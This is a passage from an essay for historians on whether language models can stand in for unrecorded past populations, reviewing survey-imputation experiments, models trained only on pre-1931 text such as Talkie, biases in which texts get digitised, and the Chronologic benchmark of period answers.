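| gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples | 0.906 | 0.882 | 0.875 | 0.048 | 0.223 |
| MICE with predictive mean matching | 0.957 | 0.954 | 0.884 | 0.052 | 0.266 |

When deletion depended on the answer itself, gpt-oss-120b with 100 examples had nearly the same coverage as the standard routine, at 0.875 against 0.884. But the examples were real answers from the same survey, and no such answers exist for an unrecorded population. The test without examples is therefore the closer comparison, and coverage there was only 0.778. The model's typical error in that test was no larger than the standard routine's, but its intervals were 30 percent narrower, so its results looked more certain than they should have.

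Holtdirk and colleagues could also improve their set-up in a way that historians can't. They tried 84 ways of choosing and presenting examples on a separate Pew survey, where they knew the deleted answers, and kept one of the best. They used only models that researchers can run on their own machines, which keeps survey data private, and they acknowledge that larger models might do better. One run with gpt-oss-120b and 100 examples took about 15 minutes on specialised chips, while the statistical methods took a few seconds, mostly on a laptop.

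Ignoring the people with deleted answers gave a coverage of 0.886, as good as almost any other result in that column. This can happen because, if the true relationship is a straight line, removing many of the people who gave high answers leaves fewer points at one end of the line but doesn't tilt it. Although Holtdirk and colleagues picked the questions where deletion changed the slope most, deletion still distorts a slope less than it distorts a share, which is what a historian usually wants.

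### One question about ambitious women

Coverage varied widely by topic, which the average over 140 questions hides. With 100 examples, coverage on each model's worst Pew survey fell to 0.76 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.50 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, while the standard routine never went below 0.86. Coverage was lowest on surveys about race in America and about gender and leadership.

One question in the second of these surveys asked how being ambitious affects a woman's chances of getting a top executive job. Holtdirk and colleagues repeated the whole experiment on this question 100 times with Qwen3-30B-A3B. When low answers were more likely to be removed, the standard routine's interval contained the true slope 94 times. The model's interval contained it 33 times when the model had 100 examples and never when it had none. When high answers were more likely to be removed, the counts were 88, 24 and zero.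 Copying the most common answer among the ten most similar people, without a language model, also did better than the model in both cases. The model evidently added a distortion of its own to the examples it had.

The same model did about as well as the standard routine, and sometimes better, on a question about how often people see faked videos. Holtdirk and colleagues chose these two questions as a bad case and a good one, so the results show the range of the model's performance rather than the average. But a user could not have told from the model's output which case they were in. Attitudes to gender and race are also among the things people most want to ask simulated Persians and Romans about.

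### Why accurate predictions can make bad imputations

The model that gets the most individual answers right is not always the one that best reproduces the group. Suppose the answers of 100 people with the same background are missing, and 60 of them approve of something. A model that fills in "approve" for everyone gets 60 answers right but creates a group in which everybody agrees. A model that fills in "approve" with a probability of 60 percent creates a group that looks like the real one, even though it gets only about 52 answers right (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

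This happened in practice with TabPFN, a model trained to make predictions from tables rather than text. In a preliminary test on one Pew survey, its coverage was 0.90 when it drew answers from its own probabilities and 0.42 when it always chose the likeliest answer. Across the 84 set-ups for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a ranking by accuracy was a poor guide to a ranking by coverage or by error in the slope. When deletion depended on the answer itself, the two kinds of ranking were unrelated or even slightly opposed. (Accuracy was a better guide for the smaller Qwen3-8B.)

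Researchers can instead compare shares of answers using the total variation distance, the fraction of filled-in answers that would have to change for their shares to match those of the deleted answers. Across ten methods, those with a smaller distance also tended to recover the slope when deletion depended on ideology (rank correlation 0.90), but the correlation was only 0.08 when deletion depended on the answer itself. Any method that learned from the surviving answers reproduced their skew. The models given no examples had not seen those answers, and they came closest to the true shares but had some of the worst coverage.

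Holtdirk and colleagues treat this as a warning about the measure, which it is for their purpose. It is also the study's most encouraging result for a historian who wants to know what proportion of villagers approved of the court, because it means a model with outside knowledge of a population can correct a skewed record better than methods that learn only from that record.

The outside knowledge here came from an enormous amount of text by and about living Americans, and possibly from reports of the surveys themselves, which Pew ran between 2017 and 2021. Holtdirk and colleagues tried to check for this with later surveys. On two Pew surveys about politics from 2024 and 2025, the models with 100 examples did clearly worse than the standard routine. But gpt-oss-120b kept up with the routine on the 2024 health survey, which also postdates its training text. The researchers could not separate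 the effect of new data from the effect of the topic, so it remains unknown how much reports of the surveys in the training text helped the models.

They suggest using language models to propose ways the missing people might differ from the rest, then checking how much the conclusions change. This resembles Manski's limits on the difference between the two groups. An analyst would treat the simulated 60 percent as one scenario among several, so a bad guess would distort the conclusions less.

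### Deleting the most vulnerable

The Pew experiment left some answers from every kind of person in the data. A harsher test removes a whole group, as when no letters by bonded labourers survive. Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, tried something like this with a survey of 946 Florida residents, taken in the weeks after Hurricane Milton in 2024. They set aside 189 people for testing and used the other 757 as training records.

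Wang and colleagues counted four vulnerabilities: having a low income, not being white, renting an apartment or living in a mobile home, and having a health difficulty. Of the 189 test respondents, 72 had at least two. In the most severe condition, they deleted those people's answers to every question about preparing for the hurricane, to imitate a survey that misses people displaced by the storm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then filled in the missing answers using background facts such as age, income and household size, in several set-ups that gave it different amounts of help.

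The table gives the root-mean-square error, which weights large mistakes heavily, on a scale from 1 to 5. Bias is the average signed error. missForest is a statistical method that combines many decision trees.

| Method | Error when less prepared people lost more answers | Error when vulnerable people lost the whole block | Bias when vulnerable people lost the whole block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, no examples | 1.580 | 1.677 | +0.611 |
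| Claude, most help | 1.436 | 1.439 | −0.121 |
| missForest | 1.320 | 1.496 | −0.631 |
| MICE with predictive mean matching | 1.529 | 1.671 | +0.145 |

When given the most help, Claude had the lowest error of any method in the most severe condition, 1.439 against 1.496 for missForest. That gap is under 4 percent and comes from 72 vulnerable people, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether it could be due to chance. missForest had a lower error than Claude in the other three conditions, including the one where deletion depended on how well people had prepared. None of these errors is small. If real answers were spread evenly over the five levels, always guessing the middle one would give an error of 1.41.

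Whether this result is evidence about unrecorded people depends on what help Claude was given. In the severest condition, vulnerable people's answers were hidden only among the 189 test respondents, although Wang and colleagues write at one point that vulnerable respondents were entirely absent from the observed evidence. The 757 training records stayed complete. If the two groups had a similar make-up, nearly 300 of the people in those records had two or more vulnerabilities and had answered the questions about preparation. The best-performing set-up used the training records to give Claude a summary of how answers were distributed, the full answers of the five people most like the person in question, and the average difference between vulnerable people's answers and everyone's.

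The test used data from one group of vulnerable Floridians to help fill in answers for another. It resembles the case of the steward's notebook in the invented district, where the estimates relied heavily on evidence about comparable people. Without data from the second group, Claude's answers were on average 0.6 of a level too high, and its error was about the same as MICE's.

The deletion rule also relied on income, race, housing and health, which all stayed in the data as background questions. Wang and colleagues call the condition missing not at random, but by the definition used here it is closer to a failure of overlap in the test data, which the training records then corrected.

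They also found that a small average bias can hide large errors in opposite directions. In a separate condition, low-income and minority respondents were more likely to have answers hidden. Claude with the most help had an overall bias of only −0.08 in that condition, but its answers were 0.23 of a level too high for less vulnerable people and 0.46 too low for the vulnerable. With five random examples, the two errors (+0.34 and −0.41) cancelled almost exactly.

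Wang and colleagues did not publish the same split for the most severe condition, so its small bias of −0.121 deserves some caution. In a separate breakdown of what each kind of help contributed, they report a bias of +0.298 for the same set-up and condition, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

### Filling in whole years

The most favourable results come from *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023), which trained a model on survey answers instead of relying on prompts. Kim and Lee used General Social Survey data covering 68,846 Americans and 3,699 questions from 1972 to 2021, and reduced every answer to yes or no. A small language model, Alpaca-7B, turned the wording of each question into a list of numbers. They left Alpaca unchanged and trained additional components that learned a similar list for each respondent, from that person's other answers, and one for each year.

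The researchers hid answers in three ways and scored the model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen "yes" a higher probability than a randomly chosen "no". Random guessing scores 0.5. When scattered answers were hidden, the model scored 0.868, slightly above a simpler statistical method at 0.856. When all the answers to a question from one year were hidden, it scored 0.862, against 0.807 for that method and 0.727 for MICE. When every answer to a question was hidden, it scored 0.701.

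The second result matters to historians because it amounts to asking people of the past a question that nobody asked them. The model's estimate of the share who agreed was within five percentage points of the truth in 74 percent of such cases. Kim and Lee also estimated support for same-sex marriage back to 1972, although their data on that question began only in 2006. Polls by other organisations between 1992 and 2015 showed much the same rise, but they can't confirm the estimates for the 1970s and 1980s. In 624 comparisons with outside polls, from years when the General Social Survey had not asked the question, the model's estimates correlated with the polls at 0.79. In years when the survey had asked, its own results correlated with such polls at 0.82, so the model could hardly have done much better.

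These results are strong, and they seem to conflict with the Pew experiment, partly because the two studies measured different things. Holtdirk and colleagues object that Kim and Lee scored predictions without checking whether intervals computed from the imputed data contain the true value as often as they should. Kim and Lee partly answer this objection by comparing predicted shares with real ones, but they found that their model understated how much people within a group disagree.

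Kim and Lee's deletion was also less severe than the Pew experiment's. They report that their model beat the statistical methods even on data missing not at random, which they created by removing 10 percent of answers according to traits such as age, race and income. They withheld those traits from the model, but the answer itself did not directly affect whether it was removed. The Pew experiment removed half of the answers, and a person's answer affected how likely it was to be removed.

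Most of the difference probably comes from the information the model had about each respondent. A respondent from 1975 had never answered a question about same-sex marriage, but had answered many others, and people's opinions on different questions tend to be correlated. When Kim and Lee shuffled what the model had learned about each respondent among the respondents, the AUC for missing years fell from 0.857 to 0.720. Shuffling the years hardly changed it. The model would have no individual information about someone who never answered any questions.

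Even when the model had all of real respondents' other answers, its estimates for questions with no answers in its data were within five points of the truth only 17.5 percent of the time, and within ten points 34 percent of the time. Kim and Lee caution against substituting such estimates for survey data. Estimating the views of an unrecorded population is harder still, because nobody in it has answered any question.

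Kim and Lee's model was also somewhat less accurate for racial minorities and for people with less education or income. The same gaps appeared in a statistical method that uses no text, so skewed training text can't be the whole explanation. Kim and Lee think these respondents' opinions may be less tightly connected to one another, which would make one answer less useful for predicting another. If that was also true of people in the past who left few records, their opinions would be harder to predict even from a fair sample of their words.

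### Everyone in these tests took part

All of these experiments hide answers that people gave. Holtdirk and colleagues used only people who had answered the question being tested and all twelve background questions. Survey researchers distinguish item nonresponse, where a person skips a question, from unit nonresponse, where a person is missing from the survey altogether. These experiments imitate item nonresponse. When one answer is hidden, researchers still know the person's age, religion and party, which is more than historians know about most farm labourers.

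Deleting a participant's answers also doesn't make that person similar to someone who refuses to take part. The General Social Survey's response rate was 17 percent in 2021, compared with an average of 72 percent. Kim and Lee's model was no less accurate that year, but they could test it only on answers from the 17 percent who responded.

This problem is worse in the Florida survey, which reached people through an online panel within weeks of the storm. A renter who had lost her home and internet connection was unlikely to be in it. Wang and colleagues used vulnerable people who had completed the survey to represent those who could not. A stricter test would also remove every vulnerable person from the 757 training records, to show whether a model can infer one group's answers from another's. Even then, the hidden answers would come from people with the time and means to fill in a questionnaire.

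## Whose voices are in models trained on old texts

The models in those experiments were trained on text about the present, which suits a survey of living Americans but not a simulation of the dead. Neither prompting nor fine-tuning had fully removed the modern influence, so Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded in 2025 that simulating past perspectives may require training on period text from the start. Several groups have since built models that way. This removes most of the hindsight, but a model trained on old print alone can learn about the people of its period only from those whose words were printed.

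### How to build a model that stops in 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest model trained on old texts that its makers knew of when they released it that April. Talkie has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The texts run only to the end of 1930 because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States.

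Levine and colleagues' stated aims are mostly about AI. A model that has never seen a computer program offers a clean test of whether language models can learn to program from a few examples, and one with a 1911 cut-off might show whether a model could arrive at general relativity independently. But they also open their announcement by asking whether readers have daydreamed about talking to someone from the past, and they built a chatbot so that people could try it.

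A cut-off date can let in later text because libraries misdate some books and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to others. Levine and colleagues used software to filter out documents containing word sequences that don't belong before 1931, but it missed some. When a user asked who was president in 1936, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. It also has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

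In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found a cause of such leaks in TypewriterLM, their 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. The catalogue data they used may date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 could get past the filter. The model learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 from one of these volumes. A team at the University of Zurich has trained a family of smaller models, Ranke-4B, on 80 billion tokens, with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. Daniel Göttlich, posting in an online forum as DGoettlich (2025), explained that the team drops documents whose dates are marked as uncertain in the source, and uses the latest date when a document has several possible ones.

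Later facts that leak into the training data are easy to recognise. Luo and colleagues point out that later social values may leak in too, and these are much harder to detect. If a model trained on Victorian texts gives a surprisingly tolerant answer, the source might be an unusual Victorian writer or a book from 1965 that was misdated.

Text recognition causes another problem. Texts from 1930 were not published digitally, so developers rely on software that turns pictures of pages into text. Conventional software makes many errors unless the layout is simple and the scan is clean. In one copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, it turned the Emerald City into the "Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, training on such text gave only 30 percent of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning rules raised this to about 70 percent.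 Newer AI-based software is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts. These errors probably affect some kinds of writing more than others, because an advertisement like the one for Jane, squeezed into a newspaper column, is harder for software to read than a page of a well-printed book.

A newly trained model only continues text, so developers must also teach it to answer questions. They usually do this with modern conversations, which would bring in modern attitudes. Levine and colleagues instead first trained Talkie on questions and answers based on old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Talkie answer new prompts and trained it to favour the kinds of answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge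 that this modern feedback inevitably shapes Talkie's behaviour. For example, an earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles after the stage in which Claude judged its answers.

Luo and colleagues were stricter, taking all the answers they used to teach TypewriterLM conversation from documents published before 1913. Software rejected any answer with a word that wasn't in the source passage, apart from common function words such as "the". But Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions, which people then reviewed. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on period text did best when scored on the probability they gave to suitable answers, but could not compete with commercial models at writing their own.

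### From a population to a training corpus

Leakage and bad scans are problems that developers can reduce with more work. They can do much less about who wrote the texts in the first place. A group's presence in a corpus is roughly the product of

number of people × share who wrote × share of writers who got into print × share of their print that survives × share of that print that libraries scanned × share of the scans that developers used.

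(A fuller version would also count how much each person wrote.) If any factor is zero for a group, none of its own words reach the model, however careful the later steps are. This is the same failure of overlap that occurred with the bonded labourers in the invented district.

In 1839, the Registrar General began to compile tables of how many people in England signed the marriage register and how many made a mark because they could not write their names. About a third of grooms and nearly half of brides made a mark. Signatures overstate how many people could leave a written record, since many who could sign could write little else. The share who made a mark later shrank. In one Liverpool parish, it fell among grooms from about a third in 1839 to under 5 percent by 1927.

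Getting into print was far harder than learning to sign one's name. Publishers in the British Isles brought out 94 new novels in 1838, or about one for every 250,000 people. More people could get into print through newspapers, sermons and pamphlets, but very few of them were farm labourers.

In *What Library Digitization Leaves Out*, Riddell and Bassett (2020) checked which novels from 1836 and 1838 had become available online. They searched four major digital libraries for scans of the first editions of all 94 novels from 1838 and a random 32 from 1836.

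| Novels from 1836 and 1838 | Published | Scanned | Share scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| By women, one volume | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| By women, several volumes | 22 | 20 | 91% |
| By men, one volume | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| By men, several volumes | 44 | 42 | 95% |
| Author's sex unknown, one volume | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Author's sex unknown, several volumes | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| All | 126 | 106 | 84% |

Multivolume novels had more prestige, and libraries may have been keener to collect them. But prestige doesn't obviously explain all of the selection. The British Library had scanned none of the 37 multivolume novels from 1836. Riddell and Bassett put the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 13,000 and have no explanation for it.

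Scanning reduced women's share of novels only slightly, from 40 percent of those published to 37 percent of those scanned. Even if libraries had scanned every novel, the collection would contain nothing by the brides who could not sign their names. Novel writing was also unusually open to women, who wrote very few of the patents and court judgments in a corpus like Talkie's.

Books were more likely to survive, because the law required publishers to send copies to certain libraries. Ballad sheets and handbills, which poorer people were more likely to read, survived less often.

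The developers then choose from what libraries have scanned. Almost 98 percent of TypewriterLM's text comes from a single collection, the digitised books of Harvard Library. Riddell and Bassett note that very few British first editions crossed the Atlantic, so a copy in a North American library such as Harvard's has been through an extra round of selection, which suggests that somebody thought it worth the cost of shipping.

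TypewriterLM's corpus includes the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, where servants, sailors and pickpockets gave evidence. The proceedings make up about one in every 1,400 tokens, and the corpus has nearly five times as much text from Parliament. Talkie's corpus apparently contains no text taken directly from handwritten documents, so the 200 letters from the invented district would have qualified only if someone had printed them.

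### A London physician in about 1860

The historian Benjamin Breen, who advised the Talkie project as a volunteer, tried to find out whom the finished model resembles. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), he reports asking 100 separate copies of Talkie what year it was. The median answer was around 1860, about seventy years before the cut-off. When he asked about the president of the United States, one answer was Mr Buchanan, with Mr Lincoln expected to succeed him, which was true for a few months around the end of 1860.

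The training text may contain a lot of mid-Victorian writing, but the etiquette manuals probably matter too. One that Levine and colleagues used, *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette*, dates from 1859. Breen thinks such books made the chatbot sound more like someone in a Victorian parlour, even though the underlying model has learned plenty about the 1920s. Asking the underlying model what year it is, before any conversational training, would help to separate the two explanations.

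Breen also asked 70 copies about their profession, age and place of residence. The answers described mostly men, and a surprising number of Londoners. The professions included physician, journalist, gentleman and compositor. The compositor was a working man, but his job was to set type for a printer, so he too worked with text. In the British census of 1851, by contrast, the two largest occupations were farm work and domestic service.

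These tests were informal, and a user can easily override the default by telling Talkie to answer as a dairymaid. But most of what the model has learned about dairymaids comes from people like the physician and the journalist, and changing the persona adds no testimony from dairymaids themselves.

The same difficulty affects two of Breen's more interesting ideas. One is to use Old Bailey transcripts instead of etiquette books for a historical model's conversational training, to capture a different kind of experience. This would probably make the model sound more like a witness, but it would still have learned most of its facts and opinions from the original corpus. Witnesses in a criminal court also choose their words carefully, especially if they are the accused.

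Breen's other idea is to simulate a thousand ordinary French people of the late eighteenth century, using parish registers, probate inventories, court testimony and similar records, and have them debate whether to overthrow the monarchy. The records could show that a man was a cooper with two children and a debt to the miller. Unless he also left testimony about the king, his politics would have to come from the model. Breen says the debate would not show what happened in 1789, and he recommends it as structured speculation. He considers replacing historical sources with such models one of their worst uses, along with chatting to a simulated Abraham Lincoln.

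### What kind of claim can a model support?

Thierry Poibeau, a French computational linguist, argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) that these models capture the structure of surviving archives and do not simulate past minds or populations. His "validity ladder" separates textual, discursive and population-level claims. The language model Talkie once produced the statement that a woman "is inferior to a man intellectually", which Polay, Farr and Jack quote in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, their critique of the model on the website Active History. A researcher could use that statement to support a claim of each kind.

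The most modest claim a researcher might draw from the model's output is that English books and newspapers from before 1931 often express the same opinion. This claim is about texts, and the output gives the researcher a reason to test it by searching them.

A discursive claim concerns what people could say in public and expect others to accept. For example, a researcher might claim that a magazine writer in 1880 could call women less intelligent than men without arguing for it. If the model often generates this opinion unprompted and without justification, that is some evidence for the claim. The researcher would still need to read the magazines to find out who objected. Feminists published too, and a reader who sees only the model's most common answer would miss them.

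The researcher's broadest claim might be that most people in England held this opinion, including the brides who signed with a mark. The model's output could be the same whether those brides agreed, disagreed or found the question absurd, because so few of their views reached the corpus. The researcher would need some other reason to think the brides resembled the people who wrote.

Some projects aim for this top rung. The Prairie Institute's *Call for PhD* on "simulating the dead" proposes populations of "virtual ancestors" that give plausible psychological responses, much as Varnum and his co-authors had suggested. Göttlich and colleagues hope that historical models will extend measures of attitudes and beliefs into the past. The Zurich project's description, reproduced on SourceForge, more modestly suggests that its models can be "aggregate witnesses" to the *textual culture* of their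 era. Göttlich and colleagues also report a warning from Ahmad, a participant in their Zurich workshop, that which archives survive, what people choose to digitise and which languages dominate all shape these models.

Poibeau seems right about what the models represent, but that doesn't rule out every inference about people outside the archive. The historian could learn something about the labourers from the steward's notebook because the villagers' letters showed how the steward misread people. A historical model would need a similar check, which nobody could design until the model's makers said which texts it learned from. With Talkie, even claims about the texts need care, because etiquette manuals and two versions of Claude helped shape the chatbot's answers. The version without conversational training is a safer guide to the texts.

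### The dispute over Talkie

Polay and colleagues object to how Levine and colleagues chose Talkie's training text. Chloë Farr, one of the three critics, met Levine and Radford five months before the release, expecting to discuss text recognition. She says they mostly asked her where to find training data, and that they showed only vague interest when she asked what they would leave out and how they would acknowledge the gaps, which they considered outside their current scope. The critics conclude that the team used what was easy to find, and that the model represents the past "in the voice of its narrowest slice".

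Levine and colleagues acknowledge several limits, including leaks, poor transcriptions and the influence of modern AI on Talkie's conversation. They used mainly English texts because checking sources requires deep familiarity with them, and they call adding other languages a high priority, partly to include more diverse perspectives. They also warn that Talkie reflects the culture and values of its training texts and can produce offensive answers. Polay and colleagues complain that the team has not released the training data, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether an opinion comes from novels, newspapers or court reports.

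The critics' demand for a more representative corpus is harder to meet. They concede that much was never printed, that libraries have not digitised much of what was, and that the varied material needed for anything like a full archive doesn't exist in machine-readable form. A more careful team could have included more letters and court testimony and published a list of what was missing, but it could not have included words that nobody wrote down.

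Polay and colleagues also object to the chatbot itself. When a user asked whether it would let a black professor teach its child, Talkie answered no and recommended keeping the races separate. They worry that casual users will take such answers for the general opinion of 1930, when they come mainly from a white elite, and they want the developers to add guardrails. After the release, the developers added a filter that hides some answers behind a warning and a button marked "Show it anyway". Polay and colleagues reply that an accurate warning would explain that the answer is probably incomplete and at best a narrow view of the past.

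That would be a clear improvement, because users are now warned that an answer may offend them but not told whose opinion it is. Training Talkie to avoid racist answers would be worse, because the model would then misrepresent the racism that was in print, and users might think the period was more tolerant than it was. The critics attribute such views largely to the white elite, but many poorer white people may have shared them. A corpus dominated by elite writers can't show how common an opinion was among everyone else, so it supports neither the critics' claim nor the casual user's.

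### Using the model to study the living

A model can misrepresent the people of 1930 and still be useful for studying how people today react to it. Yakura and colleagues call such a study a "Time Machine Experiment". They describe a historical model as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, not as a person sampled from a past population. To draw conclusions from such an experiment, they say, researchers must document the texts behind the model, check every part of the system for later knowledge, and record what participants saw. Researchers must also be clear about which differences between the groups could explain the result.

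In their own experiment, 61 percent of the participants assigned to Talkie thought beforehand that people today valued morality less than people did a century earlier, and 41 percent thought so afterwards. Among those assigned to GPT-5.5, the figure barely changed, from 54 to 50 percent. Because researchers assigned participants to the models at random, this is good evidence that using Talkie changed minds. That conclusion holds even though Talkie's training text came from a narrow group.

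The age of Talkie's attitudes matters for whether participants' new opinions were more accurate. Yakura and colleagues based the test items on old survey questions, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband can support her. They sampled several completions from each model and chose one for all participants to predict, favouring the position the model took most often, so participants would not have seen any disagreement in the old texts. The interface called Talkie "1930-AI", but if its attitudes date from the year it usually gives when asked the date, participants may have revised their view of the 1920s in response to attitudes closer to those of the 1860s.

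They also applied what they learned to people Talkie had no information about. Their average rating of how much people valued morality 20 years ago fell from 5.62 to 5.24, a larger drop than in the other group (5.65 to 5.45). Yakura and colleagues suggest that participants who lowered their view of the distant past also adjusted their view of the years in between.

The label may have caused part of the effect, since participants knew whether they were using a historical model. GPT-5.5 is also much more capable than Talkie. Yakura and colleagues propose a closer comparison between Talkie and its "modern twin", which has the same design but was trained on web text. Another version of the experiment could tell half of Talkie's users who wrote its training text, to see whether they still attribute its opinions to everyone alive at the time.

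## Testing models against historical records

Researchers can't survey the people of 1930, so several recent tests compare a model's answers with documents from the period. Some check only whether a sentence sounds old, while one checks whether models give correct answers about the kinds of work Americans did.

### Sounding like 1914

In 2025, Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-4o paragraphs from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year, and had it continue in the same style. They had trained another model to estimate when a passage was published, and its estimates for GPT-4o's prose peaked in the twenty-first century. The difference between these dates and those for the real passages was 0.31, on a measure where 0 means identical. Showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one raised the difference slightly, to 0.35. After the researchers fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4o-mini on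 about two thousand passages from the period, the difference for that model was 0.002.

The researchers then had human readers judge answers on subjects that people now understand differently. One was beriberi, which is caused by a vitamin deficiency but which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus. Three experts judged the answers one at a time and found the task very hard. Even after practice, they disagreed in about a fifth of cases, partly because nobody was sure how ethnocentric an answer had to be to pass for one from 1914.

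So the researchers made the task easier. A new group of experts saw four answers to each question, one from a period book and three from models, and picked the one they thought was real. They chose the period book 56 percent of the time, the fine-tuned model 30 percent, GPT-4o 10 percent and GPT-4o-mini 4 percent. The experts did much better than chance but still missed the real passage almost half the time, and someone chatting with a simulated Edwardian has no real passage to compare the answers with.

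### Matching a particular writer

Those models date from 2024. In September 2026, Underwood and colleagues published Chronologic, a much larger test with 866 questions. Almost all the correct answers come from 187 English-language texts of 1831 to 1930, including diaries, letters, newspapers, trial records and novels. The researchers avoided famous authors, whose books commercial models may have memorised. To check for memorisation, they asked four models to fill in obscure names from 16 of the books, and the models got none right in 240 attempts.

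Most of the harder questions specify whose view the model should give. In one, the model must answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist, would have in 1922 if asked how central Thomas Macaulay, a British official, was to Western education in India. Basu's book credits Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his minute on education. One of the wrong answers, which credits Macaulay, comes from a colonial government report of 1882, so both the opinion and the prose are authentic to the period.

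Other questions in Chronologic check for hindsight. For example, a model answering from the perspective of a 1924 radio handbook should reply "insufficient information" when asked about the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, because nobody had such an antenna until the 1940s. But a simulation of an unrecorded population would need to decline questions about opinions that people may well have held but nobody wrote down, and Chronologic doesn't test for that.

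### Two ways of scoring

A language model can assign a probability to any text, so the first way of scoring gives the model a question, the real answer and several wrong ones, and checks which answer gets the highest probability. Talkie did best. Before its conversational training, it put the real answer first on 39.5 percent of the questions about filling a gap in a passage, 24.9 percent of those about writing for a given context, and 44 percent of those about knowledge and inference. A model of the same design trained on web text scored 18.2, 13.6 and 34.1 percent, which is good evidence that old training text helps. Some modern models did worse than random guessing on the longer answers, because they can assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern prose than to the right one in old prose.

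The second way is to let the model write its own answer. For 520 of the simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares this with the real answer, without knowing which is which, and the model passes if its answer is at least as good. (Anthropic's models are missing from the results because Claude models were the judges.)

The other 346 questions, including all the writing tasks, have many acceptable answers. For these, Claude Sonnet 5 compares the model's answer with each of the real and wrong answers in turn and picks the one that better fits the context. Software then converts the wins and losses into strengths, much as chess ratings do, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

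P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(strength of B − strength of A)).

One question concerns what an American army engineer of 1861 would say about whether rifled guns would replace the big smooth-bore guns in coastal forts. Two real passages have strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, and GPT-4o's answer has a strength of −1.65. By the formula, GPT-4o's answer would beat the weaker real passage only about 5 percent of the time. The answer was to keep both kinds of gun "until rifled technology matures further", but an engineer in 1861 could not have been so sure that the technology would mature.

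Finally, the researchers score each answer out of 100 by how far its strength is from the average strength of the real answers. GPT-4o's answer got 16. They set the scale so that an average real answer gets 90; without that adjustment, it would have got between 33 and 65. A score of 72 therefore doesn't mean that 72 percent of a model's answers are right.

The table gives scores for answers the models wrote themselves. The last column shows how closely the apparent dates of a model's prose match those of real prose from the right years.

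| Model | Filling gaps | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference | Matching the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chatbot version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong contexts | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 |
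| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

Talkie drops from first on the first test to nearly last on the second, partly because the first test compared it with weaker models. That test needs access to a model's probabilities, so the researchers ran it only on models that anyone can download, which excluded the GPT models. But they ran both tests on Qwen2.5-72B, and Talkie falls behind that model too. On knowledge and inference, Talkie led by 44 to 38 when the researchers scored probabilities and trailed by 22.6 to 50.2 when the models had to write. Talkie's chatbot version also seems to have trouble following complicated instructions, which lowers its score even where its training text contained the answer.

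The two methods also measure different abilities. The writing test requires a model to produce one suitable answer, perhaps after long reasoning, while the probability test requires it to reflect how likely various statements were at the time. Suppose 30 percent of writers in 1880 approved of dancing and 70 percent disapproved. A model could write a flawless passage for each side and still get those percentages wrong. A researcher who wants a silicon sample needs the percentages, and on the probability test even the best model put the real answer first less than half the time. Underwood and colleagues conclude that none of the models scored high enough to be a firm basis for that sort of research. Even a model that did would be estimating percentages among writers, not among people who left no written record.

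### Right period, wrong person

The researchers tested whether the descriptions of the writer make a difference by giving GPT-5.4 the same questions with the descriptions shuffled, so that it might answer a question about Indian education as somebody else. Its score for writing in context fell from 68.0 to 54.3, and its other two scores fell by 6 or 7 points.

So the model does use the description, which supports persona prompting. But 54.3 is higher than GPT-4.1's score with the correct descriptions, so much of the score must come from the question itself or from general knowledge of the period. A historian who gave a capable model a badly mistaken description of a person could still get a fairly convincing answer.

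The best models can now usually match the prose style of a given date. When GPT-6-Astra imitates prose from 1884, the dating model typically places the result within four years of that date. But exaggeration still distinguishes the models' writing from real period prose. Characters in their nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where characters in real novels of the period wouldn't, and the women can be implausibly pious. A simulated villager with the same fault would be more devout or deferential than real villagers were, and a reader who expected devout villagers would be unlikely to notice.

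The models can often spot such faults. When the researchers asked reasoning models to choose between the real answer and a low-scoring answer the models had written themselves, they picked the real one 71 to 84 percent of the time. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 5 correctly identified as fake a sentence about sleeves, supposedly from an 1871 ladies' magazine, because it named no fabric or type of sleeve. A real fashion writer had to include those details so that readers knew what to ask for in the shop.

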